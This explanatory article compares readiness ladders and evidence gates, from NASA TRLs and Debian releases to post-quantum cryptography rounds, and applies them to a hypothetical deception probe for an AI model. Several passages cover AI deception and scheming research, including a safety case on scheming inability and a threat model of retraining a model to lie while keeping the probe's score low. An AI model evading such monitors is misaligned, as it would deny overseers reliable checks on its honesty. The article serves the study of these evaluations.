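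People also disagree about how to apply the levels, even at NASA. The agency studied its own use of them in 2014 and, according to its engineering handbook, produced numerous findings and clarifications on how to interpret them. Other organisations have added scales. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide to getting new technology into American military use, treats the TRL as one of five readiness areas. The other four cover manufacturing, commitment from buyers, a funded requirement and whether soldiers are willing and able to use the product. The packet lists a separate level for software as coming soon.

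### Ten levels for machine learning

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted NASA's scale to systems that learn from data. They considered the full spacecraft process excessive for most AI projects, but thought developers too often went straight from a good test score to deployment. Their version has ten levels, starting at 0.

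| Level | Name | What the team has to show at the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Sound mathematics, a stated hypothesis and a research plan |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Careful small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible support for its claims in conditions close to real ones, often simulated |
| 3 | System development | Well-designed, documented prototype code with tests |
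| 4 | Proof of concept | Usefulness in at least one application, on real and representative data |
| 5 | Capability | Completion of the checks planned at level 2, and agreed product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code that meets its specifications and the law |
| 7 | Integration | Sound data pipelines and test suites within the existing product |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Fulfilment of every technical and product requirement |
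| 9 | Deployment | Continued good performance, at regular reviews |

A system with several parts gets the readiness level of its least mature part. If a company attached the invented probe to a proven chat service, the combined system would get the probe's level.

Each level ends in a gated review, and the panel widens as the work advances. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, who may be a student's supervisor. Fellow researchers review level 1, engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everybody with a stake in the product. Some reviews include a choice of direction, such as whether to build a prototype, continue the research, or do both after level 2. The level 5 review should be hard to pass, because it commits the organisation to turning research into a product. None of the ten level descriptions requires a reviewer with no stake in the project,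 so a method could reach level 9 without the independent check that external validation involves.

The team records its evidence on a TRL Card, which accompanies the technology from level to level. Lavin and colleagues print a sample card for a tool, then at level 4, that helps specialists examine brain tissue. The card gives an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, the versions of the datasets, and the names of the owners and reviewers. It also lists the tool's limits. The tool assumes images from exactly the same sensors as in training, and a change of imaging source means retraining the full model. A human expert must remain involved, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. A similar card for the probe would put "instructed lies, Model A" next to the 0.98.

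A switchback sends work back to an earlier level. Some switchbacks follow a discovery, such as when a team finds at level 2 that it needs more basic research. Reviewers can also recommend one for a deployed system. Others are built into the process. If developers change any component of a deployed system, the new version must return to level 7 or lower. In one of the paper's cases, a product that detects defects in metal surfaces went from level 9 back to level 4. Data differed between sites, which upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added a check for this to its automated tests. In another case, a physics project went from level 4 back to level 2 to develop a faster way of working out which initial conditions could have produced an experimental result.

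A switchback of this kind can happen without anyone having made a mistake. The physicists had a working method and wanted a better one, and they could improve it while the rest of the project continued. Recording the reason for each move down would help with safety methods, because people who already rely on a method need to respond very differently if someone has broken it than if it is being improved.

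The evidence for the scheme consists of examples from projects that used it, reported by the people who designed it. They say it caught problems early, which is plausible, but they do not compare similar projects with and without it. The scheme also tests mostly for accidental failures rather than deliberate attacks. Level 6 includes some adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model, but level 8 calls for a demonstration under expected conditions, while an attacker would look for unexpected ones.

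### Minimum scores in five dimensions

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the ordinary TRL is misleading for military AI. A mechanical system usually fails in predictable, repeatable ways, so a successful field demonstration is evidence of how it will perform next time. A target-recognition model may do well in a clear-weather demonstration but fail in fog, and it could reach TRL 7 without anyone noticing this weakness. The levels also leave out the quality of the training data, how far people can understand the system's decisions, and whether operators trust the system too much or too little.

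Together with Thomas Pike, they had already proposed a remedy. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, introduced an AI Readiness Level (AIRL) with minimum standards in five dimensions:

- Alignment: whether the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement.
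- Justified confidence: whether tests across many conditions, including hostile ones, give good reason to rely on it.
- Governance: whether somebody is responsible for monitoring it, tracking its versions and shutting it down.
- Data readiness: whether the training and test data represent the conditions it will meet.
- Human readiness: whether its operators know its limits and have practised with it.

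A system must reach the minimum in all five, so a long record of operation cannot make up for a failure in one. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, report that commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as AIRL 1 in the original case studies. The 2024 paper's abstract describes these systems as hypothetical, so the cases illustrate how a system can score high on TRL and low on AIRL, but they are not evidence of how many fielded systems would.

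The five minimums are also hard to set. Browne and Bailey say that a language model that invented facts in 10% of trials would not be ready, but they give no general figure and concede that what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. They would sometimes let commanders field a system that only partly meets one criterion, if the need is urgent and everyone knows about the shortfall. This seems sensible in a war, but it makes decisions at the gate easier to dispute. They also warn that organisations can satisfy a governance requirement by ticking boxes, and they would prefer an independent team to make the assessments.

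Vasquez and colleagues built a different scale and, confusingly, also called it AIRL. It shows how a minimum rule works in detail. An assessor first finds the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked, which gives a level from 1 to 9. Six separate checks, on matters such as data quality and the legality of using the data, then each set a cap of 9 (no problem), 6 or 4. The result is

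level = min(evidence level, cap 1, …, cap 6, certification cap)

where the certification cap is 7 for an uncertified product in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. One of their test cases was a student's image-processing model that was publicly available online. The evidence suggested level 7, but a cap brought it down to 4.

A language model graded ten graduate theses in this way, with separate instances for the evidence and for each of the six checks. The average level was 4.5. When a single instance graded the same theses on a European adaptation of the TRLs, the average was 6.2, and six of the ten reached level 7, which means a prototype in operational use. One of those six had reconstructed a single physical object with a real camera. There were no expert grades for comparison, so neither average is known to be right. However, a gate at level 6 would have let through seven of the ten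 theses on the European scale and none on the first scale.

One of their rules, which caps the level only if the description mentions a problem, would be dangerous for safety methods. The rule makes sense for short descriptions of theses, which leave a lot out. But a paper on a probe that said nothing about false alarms would escape a cap that a paper reporting a problem with them would receive. On a ladder for safety claims, the level should stay low until somebody supplies the missing evidence.

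Another of their rules, that the assessor grades a claim as broadly as it is stated, transfers better. A probe said to "detect deception" is graded on deception in general, so the same evidence can support a higher level for a probe said only to "detect instructed factual lies in Model A".

Minimum rules matter because averages can hide a serious gap. The travel company Booking.com grades its machine-learning systems on 25 attributes, as Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe. Each attribute has no gap (0 points), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2), and the score is

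Q = 100 × (1 − total gap points ÷ (2 × number of attributes))

A system with no evidence of effectiveness but full marks on everything else would score 100 × (1 − 2/50) = 96. Booking.com catches such gaps by also setting five maturity levels with separate requirements for each attribute. Experiments need only reach level 1, ordinary production systems level 3, and critical ones level 5. A system is critical if, for example, it brings in more than 1% of yearly revenue or more than four teams or products depend on it. Navaie's code for AI safety similarly ties the required evidence to the stakes. Booking.com also gives full marks on effectiveness only after a controlled experiment on users succeeds and the team repeats that success six months later.

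### Gates in software release

Software projects make promotion decisions constantly, and some have reduced them to rules that a computer can apply. Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, is a good example. Developers upload new versions of a package (a program or a component of one) to a collection called unstable. From there a package can migrate to testing, the collection that becomes the next stable release. Under Debian's published rules for developers, a package normally migrates automatically when it meets these conditions:

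- It has spent 2, 5 or 10 days in unstable, depending on how urgent the change is.
- It has no release-critical bugs that the version already in testing lacks.
- It is available for all the types of computer for which developers had previously built it.
- The packages it needs are in testing or can move there with it, and its arrival would not break anything already there.

A new failure in automated tests can also delay or block the migration. Debian can reverse a promotion by removing a package from testing if a serious bug remains unfixed, although it makes exceptions for packages that much of the system depends on.

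The bug condition compares the new version with the old one, so a package with an old serious bug can still migrate if the new version is no worse. This would be a reasonable rule for updating a safety filter, but a poor one for approving the first version. How informative the waiting period is depends on how many people use the package. Ten days without a bug report mean a lot for a web browser and very little for a program with three users. Similarly, the absence of published attacks on a safety method is weak evidence that the method is robust if few people have tried to attack it.

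Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, promotes individual features instead of whole packages. Its documentation defines three stages. An alpha feature is off by default, may contain bugs, and may disappear without notice, so users should try it only on short-lived test systems. A beta feature is well tested and usually on by default, though its details may still change and users should keep it away from critical work. A generally available feature is stable, and users can rely on it for the long term.

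The people who propose a feature must write down its graduation criteria. The project's template suggests working code and initial tests for alpha, user feedback and further tests for beta, and examples of real-world use and tougher tests for general availability. It also advises waiting at least two releases between beta and general availability so that users have time to report problems. Writing the criteria in advance has the same benefit as fixing the analysis before a confirmatory test. The proposers choose their own criteria, but other members of the project must approve them.

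Kubernetes requires developers to retire a beta version of a programming interface (the commands through which other software uses a feature) within nine months or three releases of its introduction, whichever is longer. They must then promote, revise or drop the feature. Safety research has no such deadline, so a promising first result can stand for years without anyone confirming it or giving up on the method. However, general availability, the stage after beta, is partly a promise of support, so a safety ladder that borrowed these labels would again mix adoption with evidence.

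In a canary release, a company first sends a small share of its traffic to the new version of its software and keeps the rest on the old version as a comparison. The company chooses a few measures beforehand, such as errors and response times, and restores the old version if they worsen. If a faulty update receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of the requests it handles, only 1% of all requests fail before the company undoes the change.

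The old and new versions have to run at the same time, because traffic on Monday morning differs from traffic on Sunday night. The company must also decide how large a difference justifies a rollback, which is a separate statistical problem. Lavin and colleagues put canary tests at level 8, alongside shadow mode, which works like the silent mode of hospital tools.

A canary release would quickly expose a safety filter that blocked too many harmless requests, since users would complain and the refusal rate would jump. It would be much worse at revealing missed attacks, because serious attacks may be too rare to appear in a small trial. The company might also not notice one that did appear, since a successful attack looks like an ordinary request that the filter allowed.

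An attacker can also design harmful code to pass a release gate. In early 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in two releases of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending years gaining its maintainer's trust. Compromised packages passed from Debian's unstable collection into testing. In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. It had not reached Debian's stable release. Debian's conditions were suited to finding accidental faults, which the attacker had taken care to avoid causing.

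### Public rounds of attack on new cryptography

Cryptographers assume from the start that somebody will attack their work. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to find replacements. It published its formal call for submissions in December 2016 and closed it in November 2017. Both the designs and the attacks on them were public.

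| Date | Decision by NIST |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Accepts 69 candidates for the first round |
| January 2019 | Moves 26 to the second round |
| July 2020 | Moves 15 to the third round, seven as finalists and eight as alternates |
| July 2022 | Selects four for standards and keeps four others for a fourth round |
| August 2024 | Publishes standards based on three of the four selected |
| March 2025 | Selects a fifth method, HQC, from the fourth round |

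Rainbow, a digital signature method published in 2005, was one of the seven finalists. In October 2020 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that weakened it. In February 2022 he showed that a weekend on a laptop was enough to recover a secret key for the smallest version in Rainbow's second-round submission, and NIST did not select the method.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, failed even later. It built on a proposal from 2011, went through the third round as an alternate, and was one of the four candidates NIST kept on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers then declared it insecure.

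Rainbow had therefore survived for about 17 years, and the idea behind SIKE for about 11. A simple calculation suggests how much such a record is worth by itself. Suppose that a design has the same unknown chance of failing each year, and that every value of this chance was equally likely at the outset. After *n* years without a break, the probability of surviving another *m* years is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

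With *n* = 17, the probability of lasting one more year is 18/19, or about 95%, and the probability of lasting another 20 years is 18/38, or about 47%. The model is crude, because scrutiny varies greatly from year to year and cryptographers also have mathematical reasons to trust some designs more than others. But it shows how a long record can justify confidence about next year and much less about the next 20 years.

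A break can also be sudden, unlike the slow decline that hospitals watch for in a clinical model. There was a warning about Rainbow in 2020, but SIKE became useless 25 days after reaching the fourth round. Monitoring ordinary use would not have predicted this, because SIKE worked perfectly for everyone who used it honestly. Similarly, when an adaptive test fails to break a safety method, the result depends on who tried, how long they had and which techniques they knew, and someone with a new idea may overturn it in a day.

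NIST and the companies testing the candidates had prepared for a candidate to fail. Most of the leading candidates relied on related problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2022 NIST also selected SPHINCS+, a slower signature method based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would be less likely to defeat every signature standard. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on live web connections in 2019, they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. Those connections still had their conventional protection when SIKE failed.

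Safety teams could do the same by keeping an existing safeguard in place while they try a new one, and by pairing methods that are unlikely to share a weakness. Two deception probes trained on the same instructed lies would be a poor pair. The long period of open attack on cryptographic designs would be harder to copy. A cryptographic design has a fixed public specification and a fairly precise definition of a break, so attacks from different years all test the same design. Developers replace language models much faster than cryptographic designs are replaced, and people can disagree about whether a harmful answer was harmful enough to count. A probe or filter for a new model may get a few weeks of attack before release, and how much of the previous version's record still applies depends on how similar the two are.

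## Which ladders have been proposed for AI safety claims, and what does each rung test?

ECAISA, Navaie's code for alignment research, has four tiers that take account of how much people rely on a method. A few weeks of attack may be enough for a method that nobody relies on yet, but far too little for one that a company cites as its reason for releasing a model.

| Tier | What the claim is for | Minimum evidence |
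|---|---|---|
| T0, exploratory | Putting forward an early idea or hypothesis | Clear labels on conjectures, a short list of uncertainties, disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| T1, research | Steering what researchers work on | A preregistration or analysis plan, all results including failures, a package for replication |
| T2, safety | Showing that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure | An independent replication or adversarial check, a red-team report, an uncertainty audit, a stated level of disclosure |
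| T3, deployment-critical | Justifying a decision about deployment or governance | All eight ECAISA principles, except where a documented information hazard prevents it, with auditable archiving and checks against gaming |

A claim's ECAISA tier depends on its use, unlike a drug's phase, which depends on the tests the drug has been through. A company could therefore move a claim from T1 to T3 just by citing it in a release decision, while still having only T1 evidence for it. The tiers can only keep out claims with too little evidence if somebody checks the evidence before the new use begins.

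The tiers also list tests to run and documents to publish, but they don't specify what results a method must achieve. A proper report of a red team defeating a filter on every attempt would still count towards T2. Navaie requires claims to match their evidence, so the filter's inventors could hardly keep claiming that it reduces risk. But the tiers don't specify how well a filter must perform before its inventors can make that claim.

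### The invented probe at each tier

Before training anything, the team in the hypothetical deception probe example might suspect that Model A's activations look different when the model lies. The team could publish this idea at T0 if it labelled the idea a conjecture, listed what it did not know and disclosed, for instance, that it worked for the company that sells Model A.

The T1 claim would be that the probe separates answers given under the two instructions on Model A. The 0.98 isn't enough to support this because the team picked the best layer without a plan. The team would have to write an analysis plan, run a confirmatory test, report the layers that did badly and release what another team needs to repeat the work.

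The team could improve the test itself by copying a case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). That study also trains probes on instructed lies, but it counts a reply as a lie only if the model gets the statement wrong when told to deceive and right otherwise. This would remove the mislabelled examples that Kumar found. The study then scores each probe on other kinds of lie. It had data on three kinds for Meta's Llama model, but on only two of these for the Mistral and Qwen models and one for Gemma. A claim that the probes "generalise to other lies" would therefore rest on different tests for different models.

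At T2 the team would claim that monitoring Model A with the probe lowers the risk of undetected deception. An outside group would have to replicate the result or attack it, which requires access to Model A's activations. If the company keeps the model private, it could give vetted outsiders controlled access, which ECAISA allows. The red-team report would need to describe the attackers' constraints, their successes, and a threat model, such as somebody retraining Model A to lie while keeping the probe's score low. The uncertainty audit would have to state that the probe has been tested only on lies Model A was asked to tell.

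A T3 claim might be that the company can release Model A because the probe would reveal any deception. To make this claim, the company would have to meet all eight principles and state which model version and threshold the claim covers and what would trigger a new test. Even with complete documentation, it would probably have to make a weaker claim. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four got better at detecting prompted lies as model capability increased, but the researchers still considered them well short of the strong hope.

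### Scoring eight papers from 0 to 2

Navaie makes the code usable by scoring papers on each principle. A paper gets 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it meets a stated threshold. Coders may look only at the paper, its appendices and material its authors link to, and they choose the lower score when in doubt. Material described as "available on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to get access.

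Navaie tried the scoring on eight influential papers. Four are on learning from human preferences: Christiano and colleagues (2017), Stiennon and colleagues (2020), the InstructGPT paper and the Constitutional AI paper (both 2022). Two are on red-teaming and evaluation: Perez and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). The other two are Elhage and colleagues (2021), on the internal mechanisms of models, and Madry and colleagues (2018), on robustness. The table gives the average score in each group.

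| Principle | What earns a 2 | Preferences (4) | Red-teaming (2) | Mechanisms (1) | Robustness (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Transparency | Enough code and data for real scrutiny, or a concrete plan for restricted access | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, funding, privileged access, a channel for corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 Proportional claims | Metrics and baselines that fit the claim, and a robustness check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
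| P4 Independent verification | A replication, outside red-teaming, or a package built for others to attack | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P5 Stewardship | Versioned and archived files with a licence and an owner | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P6 Red-teaming | A threat model, systematic attacks and a report of what worked | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| P7 Uncertainty | A structured register of assumptions and failure modes, and a statement of remaining risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
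| P8 Decision relevance | Limits on the claim, and guidance on when to rely on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A second coder scored three of the papers, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The coders agreed exactly on 83% of them, or 20 pairs. The agreement of 0.79 that Navaie reports is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a 0 against a 2 weighs four times as much as a 0 against a 1. A κ of 0.79 means the coders' total disagreement, measured this way, was 21% of what it would have been if each had kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random.

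That is a good result, but it rests on three papers, and some of the agreement may have been easy to reach. Navaie gave all eight papers a 0 on both full reporting and uncertainty, and those two principles account for six of the 24 pairs. A second coder who noticed that hardly any paper keeps an uncertainty register could match those scores without much judgement. Every group also averaged exactly 1 on proportional claims and on decision relevance, so half the principles did not separate the groups.

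Navaie's summary of the audit describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but in the table three of the four groups averaged 0.75 or 1. A score of 1 means that a team checked its own work well but nobody outside the team checked it. At most one of the eight papers can have scored a 2, so outside verification was still rare.

The rubric's wording also needs some repair. A paper can earn a 2 on verification by releasing a package for others to attack. The summary version requires both a clear protocol and evidence that somebody used it, but the full codebook requires only one of the two, so a paper could get full marks before any outsider had tried an attack. Madry's team published its trained models with an open challenge to break them, which arguably meets the looser version, but the paper got a 1. P8 also differs between the list of principles and the rubric. The list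 describes it as "epistemic hygiene", which includes devil's advocates and clear labels on speculation, while the rubric scores decision relevance.

Navaie presents the audit only as a sign that people can apply the rubric, and plans four stages of further testing:

1. Two or three more coders from other disciplines score the same eight papers.
2. Two independent coders score a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers.
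3. Researchers match papers that follow the practices with papers that do not, and compare how often the results replicate, how often somebody corrects an error and whether later work successfully challenges the evidence.
4. A conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for one group of projects and compares it with a control group.

Navaie expects the last two stages to supply causal evidence, which seems optimistic for stage 3. Careful teams probably document their work better and make fewer mistakes, so their papers could replicate more often even if the documentation contributed nothing. A paper that releases everything is also easier to break, so a successful challenge could mean that the code is working. Stage 4 would be more convincing, particularly if projects were randomly assigned to follow the code. Until somebody runs these stages, Navaie wants ECAISA treated as a well-specified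 proposal, not a validated intervention.

### AI systems that judge people

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint from December 2025 that has not been through peer review, is about AI systems that score or sort people. One of its examples is Robert Williams, whom police in Detroit arrested in front of his home because of a false facial-recognition match. The ladder has five levels:

1. The developers test the system on curated or historical data, or have success stories to tell.
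2. They test it on held-out data, in simulations or against past cases.
3. Outside experts audit its performance, fairness and robustness, using fresh data that the developers have not seen.
4. An institution tries it on a limited scale, with monitoring and a real option to withdraw it.
5. A regulator or standards body assesses it, and monitoring continues after approval.

The required level rises with the stakes and with how hard a decision is to reverse. Level 1 or 2 is enough for product recommendations that people can ignore. A hiring screen needs an audit and a monitored pilot. A system that decides who gets welfare payments needs a pilot followed by level 5.

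This ladder has unusually concrete rules for demotion. In the preprint's hiring example, an employer tries the screen in two business units for six months. If the selection rate for any group falls below an agreed threshold for two weeks in a row, the employer pauses the tool for that type of job and investigates. The employer also records every time a manager overrides the screen. A company piloting a deception probe could likewise record what staff do about each flag and decide beforehand what would make it switch the probe off.

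The invented probe would be at level 2 because the team tested it on held-out questions. The same score was not enough for T1, which shows how little the lower levels require. None of the five levels requires anyone to try to defeat the system, although an auditor might try. Level 5, like the top of the neurosurgery scale, mixes evidence with official approval. The preprint reports no trial of the ladder.

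### Language models in software and security

*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* grades evidence about AI systems that write, repair or attack code. E1 is a demonstration on chosen examples, which shows only feasibility. E2 is a controlled benchmark with fixed data, baselines and repeated runs, which supports comparisons on that benchmark. At E3, researchers evaluate the system on real software projects by running tests or exploits, and can claim that it works on the projects they sampled. E4 adds real users over a longer period, with records of costs, incidents and maintenance, and supports claims about usefulness and risk in that setting.

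The survey also lists typical failures at each level. At E1, researchers may cherry-pick examples. At E2, test data may have leaked into training. At E3, the surrounding software can affect the score without anyone noticing. At E4, the users may be unrepresentative, or serious incidents may be too rare to count. Moving a method up a level therefore introduces new problems as well as harder versions of the old ones.

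According to the survey, two scores are comparable only if researchers control or analyse differences in seven things: the task, the model, its context, its tools, the checks on its output, the number of attempts and the amount of human help. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the best system in the original study solved 1.96% of the problems, and a later review reports 78.4% for a newer system. The survey does not treat this increase as a measure of progress in models, because almost everything else changed too. A safety filter's score could change just as much if testers gave attackers ten attempts instead of one.

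For code that has to be both functional and secure, the survey proposes a joint score:

J@k = the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts passes both the functional tests and the security checks

Counting the best of several attempts suits a claim that something is present, but not a claim that something is absent. Suppose each independent attempt has a 50% chance of passing both checks. J@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes, is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%, which is the relevant figure for a developer who will pick out the good attempt. A company that will run all ten needs the chance that they all pass, which is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

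The survey separately grades an agent's authority. At G0 the agent can only read and explain, at G1 it can propose changes, at G2 it can edit and run code in an isolated environment, and at G3 it can affect shared code, passwords or live systems. Granting G3 requires stronger evidence than granting G0. It would be useful to grade safety methods by authority too, because a probe that only writes to a log can do less damage than one that blocks answers automatically.

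### Scientific claims from brain scans

Brain Researcher, the platform described in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, lets AI agents analyse brain scans under rules that a researcher sets. Its ladder grades scientific claims, but it comes closer than the other two ladders to suiting a probe.

| Level | Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Feasibility | The necessary data and tools exist | The analysis can run |
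| L1 Minimal signal | A first held-out test or a preliminary association | There is an exploratory signal |
| L2 Robustness | The signal survives changes to the method | The result holds under stated conditions |
| L3 Controls | Tests rule out leakage and other trivial explanations | The result is internally valid |
| L4 Outside support | Held-out people, another site, another dataset or an independent benchmark | The result generalises more widely |
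| L5 Claim calibration | A review of the wording, caveats and conflicting findings | The platform accepts the claim, with or without qualifications |

The probe's score of 0.98 is an L1 result. Testing it at L2 would require different questions and random seeds. For L3, the team would have to repeat von Klinski's test, with honest and deceptive answers under the same prompt. A claim needs an external dataset to go beyond L3, but the table of levels also lists held-out people as L4 evidence, and these people could come from the original dataset. L5 is more an edit of the claim than a further test, and a claim at any level could benefit from such an edit.

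The platform's reviews end in one of six verdicts: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. In one sample record, brain connectivity predicted a measure of behaviour with a correlation of 0.190. After an adjustment for demographic factors and IQ, the correlation fell to 0.105, which is 55% of its original size and below the required 70%. The platform still accepted the claim, but limited it to one dataset, marked it as not robust to that adjustment and listed external replication as the next step.

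The reviews can also miss serious errors. In a study of schizophrenia, an AI agent counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, including results in the wrong direction. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis: all those that used two of the four connectivity measures, and none that used the other two.

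The developers then checked the review rules on 60 sample cases. The rules accepted none of the 16 invalid ones, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 19%. The developers also assembled the cases after finding the schizophrenia error, and they acknowledge that the test does not show how often the rules would accept flawed claims in real research.

### Interpretability and safeguards

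*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to research on the internal mechanisms of models. The bottom rung is association. A probe's score belongs there because it shows that certain activations accompany lies. The middle rung is intervention, where the team would change those activations and see whether Model A lied more or less often. The top rung is the counterfactual, where the team would ask whether a particular lie would have been an honest answer if the activations had been different.

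A monitor may not need to climb this ladder. A barometer can predict a storm without causing it, and a probe could similarly detect lies from activations that don't cause them. But an association is more likely than a causal relationship to fail when conditions change. A method that edits activations to make a model more honest needs evidence from interventions.

Researchers often fail to distinguish these rungs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal conclusions. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section, although some of their other counts depended on how they applied the coding rules. Lin and Liu propose a checklist for a single rung, in which authors state whether a claim is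 causal, explain what makes it so, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe what would change if that assumption were false.

For safeguards, many developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes several kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In another kind, the developer argues that it would notice and correct harmful outputs in time, and a deception probe could provide some of the evidence. The developer could also argue that training gave the model no reason to pursue the wrong goal. These are different arguments, not levels, and a developer may have to switch arguments as its models become more capable. Google DeepMind expects inability cases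 to stop working soon. The agenda also proposes stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that one assumption in an alignment plan is false.

When outsiders reviewed a DeepMind safety case, they weighed the evidence without using levels. The case argued that current models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving their developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers ask of each test result whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false:

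support = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

Suppose that a score of at least 0.95 has a 90% chance if the invented probe detects lies, and also a 90% chance if it only detects the instruction to lie. The ratio of these chances is 1, so the probe's score of 0.98 doesn't help choose between the two explanations. If a high score under a shared prompt has an 80% chance under the first explanation and a 5% chance under the second, a high score on that test would give a ratio of 16.

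The reviewers had no such numbers. They thought any probabilities would be highly subjective, and many of the tests overlapped. They concluded that the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) moderately supported the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours in the test suite. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for examining it, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

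*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes tiers based on how far outsiders can inspect the evidence for each safety claim in a conference paper. T3 claims have the lowest standing. They may provide context but cannot support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. These tiers are easy to confuse with Navaie's, since in ECAISA those conclusions would be T3 claims and would need the most evidence.

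### How the ladders compare

| Scheme | What it grades | Rungs | What permits promotion | Demotion | Tests of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie (ECAISA) | Claims in alignment research, including claims about safety methods | T0–T3 | Research practices that match the claim's use | No rule for lowering a tier, but authors state what would make them update a claim | Scores for eight papers, three of them from two coders |
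| *The Evidence Ladder* | AI systems that judge people | 1–5 | An audit, then a monitored pilot, then certification | Yes, through rollback and stop rules | None reported |
| *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* | Claims about AI systems for software | E1–E4 | Evidence from more realistic settings | No rule in the ladder | Use within the survey itself |
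| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | Scientific claims from brain scans | L0–L5 | Controls, then outside data | Later findings can contradict or replace a claim | 60 sample cases and several real analyses |
| *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* | Scientific claims made with AI | L0–L6 | Independent data or experiments, then evidence from use | Failed cases count against a claim | A conceptual proposal |
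| *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* | Claims about what happens inside a model | Association, intervention, counterfactual | Evidence of the matching causal kind | Not applicable, since the rungs sort questions | An application of Pearl's existing theory |
| *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* | Disclosure of the evidence for safety claims | T1–T3, with T3 the weakest | Fuller disclosure or qualified review | T3 evidence restricts the claim | A proposal |

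ECAISA is the only one of these ladders with a tier specifically for the claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The causal ladder applies to some safety methods, such as probes, but covers only one aspect of the evidence for them.

The same label can mean different things in different schemes, so a developer's claim of "L3 evidence" for a filter tells customers little unless it names the scheme. An L3 result in Brain Researcher has no outside support, while *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* requires independent data or an independent experiment for L3.

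A single ladder can also hide the difference between internal and external validity. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on how people verify AI systems, gives each its own scale. It places traditional AI systems at about I3 for internal validity and E2 for external validity, where E2 means tests on standard benchmarks. Two scores would describe the invented probe better than one, but the order of the work still matters. If the team took its training recipe to a second model before ruling out the instruction as an explanation, the new probe could succeed because of the instruction too, and the team would mistake that success for external support.

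Most of these schemes don't limit repeat attempts, so a team can keep testing until it passes by chance. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small AI models repair their own code, allowed each screening result only one new preregistered test, and a result that failed could not be promoted again. The study applied this rule to two unplanned findings from an earlier experiment, with p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. It treated them only as screening results, although both would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold even after the strictest correction for the number of comparisons.

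Some evidence from brain imaging suggests that gates can predict which claims will hold up. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system that puts findings through five gates: replication, correction for multiple comparisons, stability, statistical power and known confounders. Its developers later reran the gates on data not used in the original verdicts. This time, 41 of 65 confirmed claims (63%) passed the replication gate, compared with 22 of 144 withheld claims (15%). Only 25% of the confirmed claims passed all five gates in the rerun, largely because many of the new tests had too little statistical power.

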